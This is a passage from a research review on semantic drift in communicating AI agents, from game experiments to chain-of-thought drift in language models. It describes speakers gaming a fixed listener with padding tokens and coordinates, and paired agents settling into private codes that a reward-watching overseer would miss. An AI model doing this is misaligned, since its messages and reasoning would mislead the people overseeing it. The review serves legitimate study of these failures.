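Later experiments with larger models give more support to using a fixed listener. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) trained a captioning model to help a frozen CLIP model find the right picture among 100. People then used its captions to choose among ten similar pictures. They were right 47.6% of the time, compared with 36.2% using captions from the model before this training and 42.8% using the original human captions, which came from web pages and were often vague. Yet the new captions were less like the human ones, and their BLEU score fell from 7.32 to 3.92. Moving away from human wording can therefore be an improvement. One caption wrongly called a cartoon character a bird, but it also mentioned a pink nose, which was enough for people to find the picture.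 A false caption, like the one about the tent, can succeed without any word taking on a new meaning.

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to describe an object so that a frozen listener could point to it. People's success rate rose from 75.2% to 86.0%. But a version rewarded for bringing the listener closer to the object with each word did better with a machine listener it had not trained with (52.1%, up from 45.7%) and slightly worse with people (73.9%). More than half of its messages contained double spaces, apparently because extra tokens gave the training listener more chances to find the object. Another version occasionally sent bare coordinates, which only a machine can use. In both cases the words kept their meanings, but the speaker adapted its messages to a fixed listener.

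When Wright and Suhr removed the KL penalty from one speaker, the training objective eventually reached higher values on held-out pictures, but messages shrank to one or two tokens and overall performance fell.

A fixed listener does not prevent useful shorthand either. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a speaker produce four descriptions of a picture on each turn of a repeated game, and trained it to prefer the shortest one the listener understood. When the speaker played with people using photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over the game, while human success rose. The training listener had learned from human captions and stayed fixed while the speaker trained, so a shortened description was rewarded only if that listener could still understand it from the words and the earlier turns.

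## When the listener changes what an instruction means

Fluency rewards and reranking both control what the speaker sends. In Jacob and colleagues' strategy game, that control is complete because the speaker can only choose from 500 instructions that people wrote. The only things joint training can change are when the speaker sends each instruction and how the listener responds to it. The listener's responses did change, and it sometimes built a spearman when told to build a "swordman" (the game's spelling).

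The two-button game is simple enough to show exactly how a listener can lose meanings it started with.

### How a mostly English listener ends up reversed

Let *s* be the probability that the speaker sends the English message for the shape it sees, and *ℓ* the probability that the listener pushes the button the message names. The pair succeeds when both agents follow English or both depart from it, so with equally common shapes the expected reward is

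$$J = s\ell + (1-s)(1-\ell)$$

Training moves each number in the direction that raises *J*, at a rate given by the gradients:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = 2\ell - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \ell} = 2s - 1$$

Jacob and colleagues use half these values, which changes only the speed of learning. The speaker and listener each move towards English if the other follows it more than half the time.

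To see where this leads, Jacob and colleagues let the training steps shrink towards zero, so that both numbers change smoothly over time. Adding and subtracting the two equations then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(s+\ell-1) = 2(s+\ell-1), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(s-\ell) = -2(s-\ell)$$

The difference between the speaker's *s* and the listener's *ℓ* shrinks, while the gap between their sum and 1 grows exponentially. If *s* + *ℓ* starts above 1, both numbers rise to 1 and the pair speaks English, but if it starts below 1, both fall to 0, even if *ℓ* starts above ½. This is Jacob and colleagues' Proposition 1.

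Take a listener that starts at 0.6 and a speaker that starts at 0.3:

| Time | Speaker follows English | Listener follows English | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first the listener draws the speaker towards English at a rate of 0.2, but the speaker pushes the listener away from English at a rate of 0.4. The listener crosses ½ before the speaker has moved far, and after that each pushes the other further from English. The reward rises the whole time, so a designer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

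The same listener would have kept its meanings if the speaker had started at 0.45. In this model, a pair is safe if both agents start above 0.5, as they should after learning from human messages. The risk arises when only the listener has learned from people. If the speaker is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1, the listener's meanings end up reversed 40% of the time if it starts at 0.6 and 10% of the time if it starts at 0.9.

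### One listener for two opposed tasks

Jacob and colleagues address this by adding a second task with the correct buttons swapped, so that blue is right for a triangle and red for a square. Each task has its own speaker, but both speakers share one listener. "Push red" can mean the same thing in both tasks, although the speakers should send it for different shapes.

Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the probabilities that the two speakers send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. An English speaker would have *s*₁ = 1 in the original task and *s*₂ = 0 in the new one. If the designers add the rewards from the two tasks, the gradients are

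$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_1} = 2\ell-1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial s_2} = 1-2\ell, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \ell} = 2(s_1-s_2)$$

Proposition 2 states that if the speakers start out identical and the listener starts above ½, the listener keeps its English meanings, however bad the speakers' starting point is.

Suppose both speakers start at 0.3 and the listener again starts at 0.6. Sending "push blue" for most triangles is a mistake in the original task but correct English in the new one. The first speaker therefore pushes the listener away from English at the same rate, 0.4, as the second pushes it towards English, so the listener doesn't move at first. Both speakers adapt to the listener, which still mostly follows English, so *s*₁ rises and *s*₂ falls. Once they differ, the listener has a positive gradient and moves further towards English. When *s*₂ reaches 0, *s*₁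 is at 0.6 and the listener is at 0.94.

The second task changes the order of events, because the speakers' early habits cancel out until they have had time to learn from the listener. It does not make English more rewarding, since a reversed listener with two reversed speakers would also earn the full reward in both tasks. A shared listener that starts below ½ will therefore end up reversed. A second speaker with the *same* task would not have helped, because both speakers would have pushed the listener the same way.

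The proof relies on strong assumptions. Each agent has a single adjustable number and treats the two messages as opposites from the start. The tasks are exact opposites and count equally, and training has no random noise. The identical starting point also matters, because if *s*₁ starts at 0.3 and *s*₂ at 0.5, a listener starting at 0.6 ends up with the reversed code under the same equations. Jacob and colleagues leave more complex agents and messages to future work, and use an experiment to test whether the benefit holds outside this model.

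### Commanding an army

The experiment used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build units such as archers and cavalry, and try to destroy the opponent's town centre. The agents first learned to imitate people from records of 5,392 games in which one person wrote instructions and another carried them out. The speaker agent picks an instruction based on the state of the game. The listener agent sees both the instruction and the game, and chooses an action for every unit.

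In the second phase, the agents played against opponents that followed simple rules. They received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw, with no separate reward for following instructions.

To vary the tasks, Jacob and colleagues changed how much damage each type of unit does to the others. Cavalry, for instance, are especially effective against swordmen under the original rules but not under some of the variants. Each set of rules had its own speaker, and three speakers shared one listener. As in the button game, the best order depends on the rules, but "build a spearman" can mean the same thing under all of them.

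| Rules | Imitation only | Reward training on one set of rules | Shared listener, three sets of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3% | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| Variant G | 11.6% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Variant H | 26.2% | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| Variant J | 14.6% | 87.2% | 91.2% |

Reward training at least doubled the win rate in every case, and sharing a listener usually raised it further. However, each set of rules got the same number of games, so the shared listener had three times as much practice. When the pairs trained on one set of rules got three times as many games, their win rates were 86.9%, 74.1%, 91.4% and 93.0%, higher than the shared listener's in every case except variant G.

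### Partners the listener has never met

A pair with private meanings can win as often as a pair that speaks English, so these win rates do not measure drift. Jacob and colleagues therefore paired the listeners with speakers they had not trained with. One speaker had only imitated people, and the others had learned from reward under different rules. A listener that has adopted a private code should do worse with a speaker that does not share it.

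| Unfamiliar speaker | One set of rules, 15,000 games | One set of rules, 45,000 games | Three sets of rules, 45,000 games in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people, original rules | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Trained for variant D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained for variant E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Trained for variant F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

With the human-imitating speaker, the shared listener won 60.7% of games and the ordinary one 48.4%. When both had played the same total number of games, the gap shrank to 1.5 points, which could easily be chance because each figure comes from 2,000 games. With the other speakers, the shared listener led by 2.4 to 4.2 points at equal practice. Those leads are better evidence that varied tasks help, though they are much smaller than the original 12.3-point gap.

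The listeners depend on what they read. On variant D, the shared listener won only 33.2% of games with a speaker that gave random instructions, and 41% with a speaker from the wrong variant. But win rates also depend on how well the listener fights and how good the speaker's strategy is. With the human-imitating speaker, even the ordinary listener won 48.4% of games, compared with 30.3% for the imitation-only listener. The ordinary listener may have become better at carrying out instructions, or better at ignoring poor ones.

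Failure with a new partner does not prove drift either, because agents can fail to understand each other even if they have never trained together. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that pairs of people and pairs of language models both became more accurate and more concise in a communication game, while mixed pairs did not. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) attributes most failures between unfamiliar language-model agents in a small card game to mismatched assumptions about which conventions they share.

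### Why "swordman" moved towards "spearman"

Jacob and colleagues also drew instructions at random, kept those that named a unit to build, and recorded which unit the listener built in response. The results form a word–thing table of units ordered against units built. If the listener always built the unit named in the instruction, every entry off the diagonal would be zero.

The off-diagonal entries totaled 2.98 for the ordinary listener and 1.98 for the shared one. Each name can contribute at most 1, so a total of 2.98 corresponds to the listener misreading about three names every time, or more names some of the time. Mismatch was about a third lower with varied tasks.

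These totals are an imperfect measure of drift. Jacob and colleagues give no total for the listener before reward training, so some of the mismatch may come from imperfect imitation. A listener might also produce a different unit because it lacks the building needed for the ordered one. A listener that still distinguished "swordman" from "spearman" but overrode the order would lead to the same table as one that had confused the words.

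Some names changed meaning more than others. Jacob and colleagues suggest that "swordman" shifted because spearmen are slightly stronger overall in the original game, so a listener that accidentally misreads "swordman" as "spearman" wins more often. Reward training then reinforces the misreading.

This differs from the button game, where both codes earn the same reward. Suppose a pair wins 50% of its games when it builds swordmen and 55% when it builds spearmen. A listener told to build a swordman can raise the pair's win rate by five percentage points by building a spearman instead, even if the speaker is frozen and uses perfect English. The speaker could instead learn to order spearmen, which would win just as many games and preserve the word's meaning, but the reward does not favour that solution. Once the listener builds spearmen in response to either order, the speaker has no incentive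 to stop ordering swordmen.

If "spearman" keeps its old use, the two agents end up with two words for spearmen and none for swordmen, rather than with the meanings swapped. An overseer who read "build swordman" would expect the wrong army, and a commander who needed swordmen would have no way to ask for them.

One of the three rule sets used for the shared listener swaps the attack strengths of swordmen and spearmen, which may explain why varied tasks would help with this word in particular. If spearmen are better because of their attack strength, a misreading that wins games under the original rules should lose them under the swapped ones. The payoff explanation remains a hypothesis, since Jacob and colleagues did not check whether making swordmen stronger reverses the shift.

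### Holding the listener to its words

A listener can thus drift because it follows a speaker's odd usage or because an odd response pays better. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, isolate the pull of the speaker's usage. In their game the listener has to reconstruct an object *X* from the speaker's message *M*, and the agents' shared loss, which training minimises, splits into two parts:

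$$\mathcal{L} = H(X \mid M) + \mathbb{E}_{m}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)$$

The entropy *H(X | M)* measures how ambiguous the speaker's messages are. In the other term, *ρ* is the listener's interpretation of a message and *ρ*\* is the best interpretation given how the speaker currently uses that message. Only this term depends on the listener, so the listener learns purely by matching the speaker's current usage.

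Controls on the speaker's sentences do not remove either cause, because fluency scores, lists of approved instructions and even conditional scores only check the message. A speaker that always sends the correct English order passes all of these checks, but the listener can still build the wrong unit. To make the listener keep to ordinary meanings, designers have to constrain its responses, for instance by freezing it.

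A KL penalty can do this less rigidly if the designers also apply it to the listener. In *Regularized Conventions*, Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023) reduce each agent's reward when it departs from a default semantics, the way people would normally use and interpret the words. Each agent can still bend a meaning to fit the situation, as when someone says "blue" for a colour they would elsewhere call purple. Jacob, Farina and Andreas prove that under their algorithm each agent's average behaviour stays within a distance of roughly 1/λ of the default, where λ is the weight of its penalty. They used the model to predict how people interpret words in context, and did not test whether it protects against drift during training.

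Some present-day robots divide the work as in the strategy game, with a language model that writes the next step and a second model that turns it into movement. Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, point out that a robot's success rate does not show whether the written steps match what it does. They trained a separate model to score that match, but used the scores to update only the part of the robot that writes the steps. The written steps therefore move closer to the movements, rather than the other way round. This is more useful to an overseer who wants to know what the robot is about to do than to a person who needs it to follow orders.

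### What later work adds

No later experiment in this report repeats the whole design, with opposed tasks and reward training of both agents, but several are relevant to parts of it. The two-button equations suggest that extra partners don't necessarily help when they all have the same task, and the experimental results are mostly consistent with this.

In the colour-naming simulations of *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, drift from human colour words was 10.3 before reward training. After reward training, it was 39.7 with one listener, 42.0 with five and 49.2 with thirty. The speaker trained with the listeners one after another and the total amount of training stayed the same, so each listener had less practice in the larger groups. When the researchers repeated examples of rare colour words during imitation training, drift after reward training fell to about 28 in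 all three cases. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) also reports no gain in stability from larger groups of similar agents, although those agents were inventing a language rather than starting from English.

Gupta and colleagues attribute such results to a loss of variety in fixed groups, whose members adapt to each other until they all share the same private conventions. Their own method keeps adding agents to the group. When they paired speakers and listeners from five separate runs of this method, accuracy barely fell, while agents trained in fixed groups did well mainly with their own partners. The agents from growing groups also did better with people. Gupta and colleagues measured success and caption quality but did not track whether particular words changed meaning.

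Many robots now learn by imitation to turn camera images and a written instruction into movement. If each scene in training goes with only one task, the robot can succeed without using the instruction. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a robot trained to put a named fruit on a plate. When the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten attempts. By contrast, *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) cites work on a set of tasks where several are possible in the same scene. In that work, robots followed a different instruction even though the scene was the same.

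Varied training makes the listener attend to the instruction, but the listener may still not learn what the individual words mean. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built training scenes that each allow between 4 and 16 tasks, so a robot needs the instruction to know what to do. In tests of spatial words such as "behind", their best model, π₀.₅, chose the right target 99.1% of the time on familiar layouts. When they swapped the objects' positions and kept the instruction the same, its score fell to 45.5%, and an older version of the model fell from 98.2% to 0%.

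The model was using the text, since its average score across all tests fell from 55.7% to 12.3% when the instruction was blank. Guo and colleagues conclude that such robots treat an instruction as a label for a task, without connecting its words to the objects in front of them. Training with five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised another score from 72.8% to 79.0% on changed layouts, but barely changed it on familiar layouts with new combinations of known words (31.6% and 32.0%).

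These robots learned from demonstrations, so their failures show that they learned meanings poorly rather than drifted away from them. But the failures also show a limit of the remedy. In the two-button game, two opposed tasks cover every use of the messages. In a richer language, a listener can respond correctly to every instruction it has practised and still misinterpret the same words in a new sentence.

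Designers can also test the listener's words directly. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes showing agents the same events, checking which terms each agent applies, and letting them rely only on terms they use alike. Repeating the test can reveal later drift. The method reduced disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%. But two agents that have both reversed a term's meaning would also agree, so the test protects English meanings only if one of the parties is a person or a model that still uses words as people do.

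## Partial shifts in words for attributes and colours

The listener in the strategy game built a spearman for "swordman" only some of the time, which is far from a complete swap. Words for attributes such as shape and colour can also shift partly, in at least four ways. Suppose seven equally common shades run from blue (1) to green (7), and people call the middle three turquoise. In the table, b, t and g stand for the words "blue", "turquoise" and "green".

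| Speaker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average "turquoise" shade | Distance from people's "turquoise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | b | b | t | t | t | g | g | 4 | 0 |
| "Turquoise" widened | b | t | t | t | t | t | g | 4 | 0.40 |
| "Turquoise" narrowed | b | b | b | t | g | g | g | 4 | 0.67 |
| "Turquoise" moved | b | b | b | t | t | t | g | 5 | 0.33 |
| Blue and turquoise merged | b | b | b | b | b | g | g | – | – |

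The last column uses the distance *d(w)* from the word–thing table, where 0 means identical use and 1 means no overlap. Each shade gets one name, so when a word covers more shades, its neighbours cover fewer. In a merger, one word comes to cover all of another's shades, and the listener loses a distinction.

Comparing only average shades misses the speaker whose colour words have widened and the one whose words have narrowed, although both differ more from human usage than the speaker whose "turquoise" has moved. It also leaves out "turquoise" for the speaker who has merged it with another colour word, because that speaker never uses "turquoise".

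These shifts mislead a human reader in different ways, even though the widened, narrowed and moved speakers each use the human word for five of the seven shades. People would agree with the narrowed speaker's use of "turquoise" every time, but with the widened speaker's only three times in five. The narrowed speaker's errors occur when it writes "blue" or "green".

### When the listener knows more than the words say

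Such shifts are easy to count in the object game in which word 21 gradually replaced word 22. Each object has five properties with five possible values each, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible objects. After pretraining on ten labelled objects, the agents trained together on 30 more, and Lu and colleagues tested them on the rest. Lu and colleagues kept the number of labelled objects low because, with more, the agents solved the game using the correct words.

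If the ten objects were chosen at random, each value had an 11% chance of appearing in none of them, so two or three of the 25 words probably had no example. When two values of one property lack examples, the agents can assign the two leftover words to those values either way and still earn the full reward.

Lu and colleagues tracked two scores over the *N* test objects. The language score LS is the share of words the speaker gets right, and the task score TS is the share of property values the listener reconstructs:

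$$\mathrm{LS}=\frac{1}{5N}\sum_{o}\sum_{l=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}\big[s_l(o)=\mathcal{L}_l(o)\big],\qquad \mathrm{TS}=\frac{1}{5N}\sum_{o}\sum_{l=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}\big[r_l(s(o))=o_l\big]$$

Here *s(o)* is the speaker's message about object *o*, 𝓛*(o)* is the correct message, and *r* is the listener's reconstruction. The indicator **1** equals 1 when the equation in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

A listener that gave every word its assigned meaning would recover a value only when the speaker sent the right word, so the two scores would be equal. In general,

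$$\mathrm{TS}-\mathrm{LS}=P(\text{right value, wrong word})-P(\text{wrong value, right word})$$

so if TS is higher, the listener must have recovered at least that share of the values from wrong words. Some of these could be lucky guesses. If 70% of the words are right and the listener guesses among five values for the others, it reaches a task score of 76%. To reach 85%, it would have to know something about what the speaker's wrong words stand for, which is what makes the code private.

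The task score ended higher than the language score, but both rose from about 65% during joint training, so the speaker had learned some correct words along with some private ones. Equal scores would not have ruled out a private code, because a listener can misread enough correct words to offset the wrong ones it decodes. The language score also compares words position by position, so a speaker that sent the right words in a different order would score lower.

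Agents that learned the game without any pretraining used the same word for several values. If two of a property's five values share a word, the listener can get that property right on new objects at most 80% of the time. But agents could usually merge two values and still tell the 30 training objects apart by their other properties. If those objects were chosen at random, there is only about a 6% chance that two of them differ only in that pair of values. This may help explain why every pretrained speaker and listener reached 100% on the training objects, whatever the method, while their scores on new objects differed.

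### Continued practice on human examples

One remedy is to keep practising on human-labelled data during reward training. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, call this supervised self-play. In its simplest form, the agents minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}$$

where the second term grows when the speaker gives a low probability to what people wrote about a scene. Unlike a fluency score, it ties words to scenes, but only for the words and scenes in the human data.

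Lowe and colleagues found that the order of training matters. In a game with one property and ten values, they gave the agents labelled examples for only some of the words. Agents that imitated first kept those words and used the game to find sensible words for the other values. Agents that played first invented a code, and imitation then corrected only the labelled words. Different words came to stand for the same value, and the code no longer solved the task.

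In a harder game with photographs and English captions, Lowe and colleagues trained agents by alternating rounds of play and practice. The agents' performance in English usually fell after play and recovered after practice.

### Imitating a briefly trained copy

Lu and colleagues' own remedy, seeded iterated learning, uses no human data after pretraining. It repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current speaker and listener, and train the copies together on the task reward for a short time.
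2. Have the copied speaker describe many scenes, and keep its most likely message for each.
3. Train the original speaker to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps.
4. Let the original listener adapt to this speaker, which stays frozen in the meantime.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner with few examples or little time picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions, so usage that follows no pattern tends to disappear.

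Keeping only the most likely message makes this filter stronger. If the copy uses the right word for a value 70% of the time and a wrong one 30%, all the training messages it produces for that value can contain the right word. But once the wrong word becomes more likely, it can appear in all of them. In the object game, both scores were poor when the copy trained too long before the imitation step, as one would expect if its odd uses of words had become its usual ones. A complete swap of words is as regular as ordinary English, so there is no obvious reason why imitation would remove it.

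Some direct evidence supports the filter. In the translation game, the imitating speaker's English was more fluent than the copy's in most rounds. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary joint training, the English quickly got worse. In the object game, they had the speaker imitate the copy's full range of word probabilities instead of its top choices. Longer imitation then lowered the language score, presumably because the speaker was learning the copy's less common uses too.

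In the object game, seeded iterated learning achieved the highest language and task scores. With continued practice the task score still ended above the language score, perhaps because the agents overfitted to ten examples. The translation game gave a more mixed picture:

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Lack of fluency (lower is better) | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
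| Task only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Continued practice, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Continued practice, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Continued practice, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning produced the best German and the most fluent English, but its messages identified the photograph no better than before joint training. Continued practice with α at 1 did slightly better on that test, which is the only one of the four that compares messages with pictures. Picking the more fluent of the two speakers would again have meant picking the one whose messages fitted the pictures less well.

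Both methods still had trouble with rare words. Given a sentence about a woman and "her violin", speakers trained with either method wrote "his violin", although the speaker had written "her" before joint training. French uses the same word for both, so the speakers may have begun to merge "his" and "her", but one sentence is not enough evidence to be sure.

In a follow-up with longer training, Lu and colleagues found that the English of agents that kept practising on human data suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. A larger α only delayed this. At about the same point, the updates from the task and from the human data began to push the speaker in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the human data, which came from talks, and the captions used in the game. Adding practice on human data to the first step of seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse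 and gave the best English BLEU score of the methods they compared.

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) could not reproduce the success of seeded iterated learning. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, they repeated the translation game with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They tuned the method extensively and corresponded with the original researchers, but it still did worse than task reward alone on both English (27.3 against 29.6) and German (28.2 against 33.2). It also failed with the older kind of network. Continued practice did much better than seeded iterated learning, scoring 35.2 for English and 32.2 for German.

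Noukhovitch and colleagues got the best English score, 36.3, by periodically resetting the agent to a running average of its earlier versions. This matches the score of a speaker that never changed. They did not check individual words, so the evidence for any of these remedies still comes mostly from translation quality.

### Colour words after reward training

Colours are a better test of partial shifts because they vary continuously and people have named thousands of them. Zhang and colleagues took their human colour names from 15,434 successful one-word rounds of the three-colour game. The reward in joint training depended only on the probability the listener gave to the right colour. Some speakers saw all three colours and others saw only the target.

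| Speaker's training | Colour words used | Precision of words | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, target only | 8.5 | 3.59 | 14.7 |
| Imitation, all three colours | 12.7 | 3.23 | 20.3 |
| Imitation and reward, target only | 21.1 | 5.28 | 46.2 |
| Imitation with target only, reward with all three | 32.6 | 2.53 | 48.4 |
| Imitation and reward, all three colours | 34.5 | 2.60 | 47.3 |
| People | 49.0 | 2.78 | – |

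Drift is the average distance from people's word centres, on a scale designed so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look about equally different. Black and white are 100 units apart. Precision, which Zhang and colleagues call informativeness, is higher when a word covers a narrower range of shades.

Drift at least doubled in every condition. For speakers that saw all three colours throughout, it rose from 20.3 to 47.3, but the size and average precision of their vocabulary both moved closer to people's. For example, before reward training, two speakers used "brown" for a colour that one person had called "mauve". Afterwards, one speaker called it "teal" and the other called it "concrete".

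Reward training added about 22 words to the 13 that these speakers had used before, so part of the increase may come from the added words rather than from movement in the original ones. If the original words had not moved, the added ones would have to lie about 63 units from their human centres to produce the new average. That distance is very large, so the original words probably moved too, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the two groups separately.

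The difficulty of the game affected how widely speakers used a word. After reward training on easy choices, the shades a speaker called "pink" were on average about 1.5 times as far apart as after training on hard choices among similar colours. Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figure for human use of "pink", so it is unclear which speaker was closer to ordinary use.

### Is all drift harmful?

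These results suggest that not all drift is harmful, at least if harm means failing at the task. Speakers that saw all three colours communicated more successfully after reward training, even though their words had drifted. The drift score is also a poor predictor of success. Among the reward-trained speakers, those that saw only the target had the lowest drift and the lowest success.

Reward training did, however, make the speakers' word choice less like people's in one respect. People use more precise words when the choice is hard, and the speakers had learned to do this by imitation. Reward training weakened this tendency, whether the training choices were easy, hard or mixed. On a separate test with equal numbers of easy and hard choices, average precision was closer to people's before reward training than after it. The larger vocabulary may also be partly due to a training bonus for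 diverse output, because Zhang and colleagues did not vary that bonus to test its effect.

No people played with these agents, so whether the drift would harm a human partner is untested. A narrowed "pink" would probably cause little trouble, since everything the agent called pink would still be pink to a person. People also narrow words in conceptual pacts with a particular partner. But calling a mauve colour "teal" would mislead almost anyone who had to choose between those two colours. An average of 47.3 could include many shifts of either kind, so a designer cannot use it to judge how well people would understand the agent.

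### Words in communities of agents

Agents' words can also change without any training between conversations. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) compares eight weeks of posts on MoltBook, a forum for AI agents, with posts by people on Reddit and on PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board. The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it, and measured how much those numbers changed from one period to the next.

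The average movement was 0.226 on MoltBook, 0.120 on Reddit and 0.111 on PTT. This difference is in how words appear in text, and it could arise without any change in what they refer to. For example, "Moltspay" first appeared near names for payment services and later near those for software tools. The agents may have started using the name for something else, or they may have been discussing the same service in a new context. Telling which happened would require knowing what the agents were talking about, and the researchers collected no human judgements of meaning.

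The size of the difference also depends on the method. A second measure, which compares individual uses of a word, put MoltBook only about 15% above Reddit. The two measures of how much each MoltBook word had changed were barely correlated (0.11). When the researchers shuffled the text between periods, the first measure still gave 0.101 for MoltBook but only 0.017 for PTT, so much of the agents' higher figure comes from their text being more variable in general rather than from change over time.

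The study's main claim is that the agents' changes lack the continuity found in human communities. On Reddit and PTT, a word that shifted a lot in one period tended to shift a lot in the next. On MoltBook this tendency was weaker and no greater than chance. The researchers suggest that the agents do not develop shared conventions because conversations on the platform never update their underlying models. But MoltBook was only eight weeks old, and the test measures the pace of change, not whether a change lasts. A word could acquire a new meaning in one week, keep it from then on, and show no such continuity.

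Even a lasting change on MoltBook would not be semantic drift in the sense used in the training experiments, because no reward altered the agents' parameters. Comparing neighbouring words could also miss real changes, as the colour speakers suggest. In one speaker, the internal representations of many words moved during reward training, but related colours stayed close together, with "aqua", "turquoise" and "cyan" still between blue and green.

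## Do the words of today's language models change meaning under training?

Most of the agents whose words drifted in these experiments were small networks trained for a single game, and it is less clear whether large language models drift in the same way. There is good evidence that their language becomes odd during reward training, although researchers disagree about the causes. A few cases, mostly from one developer's models, suggest that ordinary words can also take on new, stable meanings. There is very little direct evidence on whether such changes happen unnoticed in messages between agents.

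Most of what we know comes from models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. This text works like a message between two agents, except that the same model writes and reads it. Designers often reward only the final answer, so a model can use a word in a new way without losing reward, as long as it reads the word the same way it wrote it.

### What a reward for right answers allows

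In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller compare two ways of training a model to reason. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. They define language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_H(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

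where *x* is a problem, and *P_H* and π are the probabilities that human language and the model give to each combination of reasoning *z* and answer *y*. Nobody can compute *P_H*, so the theory treats it as unknown but fixed.

Because the definition takes the problem into account, it would register a meaning swap that a fluency score misses. But the human distribution comes first in the divergence, whereas in the usual KL penalty the trained model's does. Drift is therefore large when the model rarely writes what people would write, and it is less sensitive to strange text that the model adds. Three imaginary models show the effect:

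| Model | Drift |
|---|---|
| Writes as people do half the time and gibberish otherwise | 0.69 |
| Solves 90% of problems that people solve 10% of the time, using the reasoning people write when they succeed | 1.76 |
| Swaps two words that people use correctly 95% of the time | 2.65 |

By this measure, the model that reasons well has drifted further than the one that writes gibberish half the time.

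Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems:

1. RLVR sets no upper limit on drift. For any level of drift, there is a sequence of models that exceeds it without expected reward ever falling.
2. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit. If each model in the sequence fits the training solutions at least as well as the one before, drift stays below a finite bound that depends on the data and the starting model.
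3. Any cap on drift costs some reward, because a looser cap always allows a higher maximum.

The first theorem holds because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. A model can keep giving the best answer while moving all its probability onto reasoning that no person would write. The theorem shows that the reward allows this drift, but not that training tends to cause it. The proof requires only that some drifted model earn at least as much reward as the starting model, while real training moves in small steps. Sullivan and Koller cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

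The bound in the second theorem can also be large. If the worked solutions used "red" for blue things, a model trained to imitate them would learn to do the same.

### Does more reward require new meanings?

The third theorem seems the most worrying, because it suggests that designers must accept drift to get the best performance. Sullivan and Koller illustrate it with problems on which human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers. If a model gets more of these right without much change in its reasoning, it must be writing wrong reasoning before right answers. They conclude that the reasoning must then have drifted from its original meaning.

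That conclusion does not follow from the theorem, because the definition also counts better answers as drift. The best possible model always gives the likeliest correct answer, while people sometimes give others. Since the model never gives those other answers, its drift is infinite, even if every sentence it writes is ordinary English. The divergence for one problem splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_H(z,y)\,\|\,\pi(z,y)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P_H(y)\,\|\,\pi(y)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_H}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_H(z\mid y)\,\|\,\pi(z\mid y)\big)$$

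The first part compares the answers, and the second part compares the reasoning that people and the model write when they reach the same answer. A model can improve its answers and keep the second part at zero by writing what people write when they get the problem right. The second model in the table does this, so its drift of 1.76 comes entirely from better answers. Sullivan and Koller assume that people give every possible solution a nonzero probability, so their theory allows for such reasoning even on the hardest problems.

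A cap on drift may also limit accuracy only slightly. If people get a problem right 95% of the time, a model needs a drift of only about 0.04 to reach 99%. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not established how much drift practical training requires, and they did not test the third theorem experimentally.

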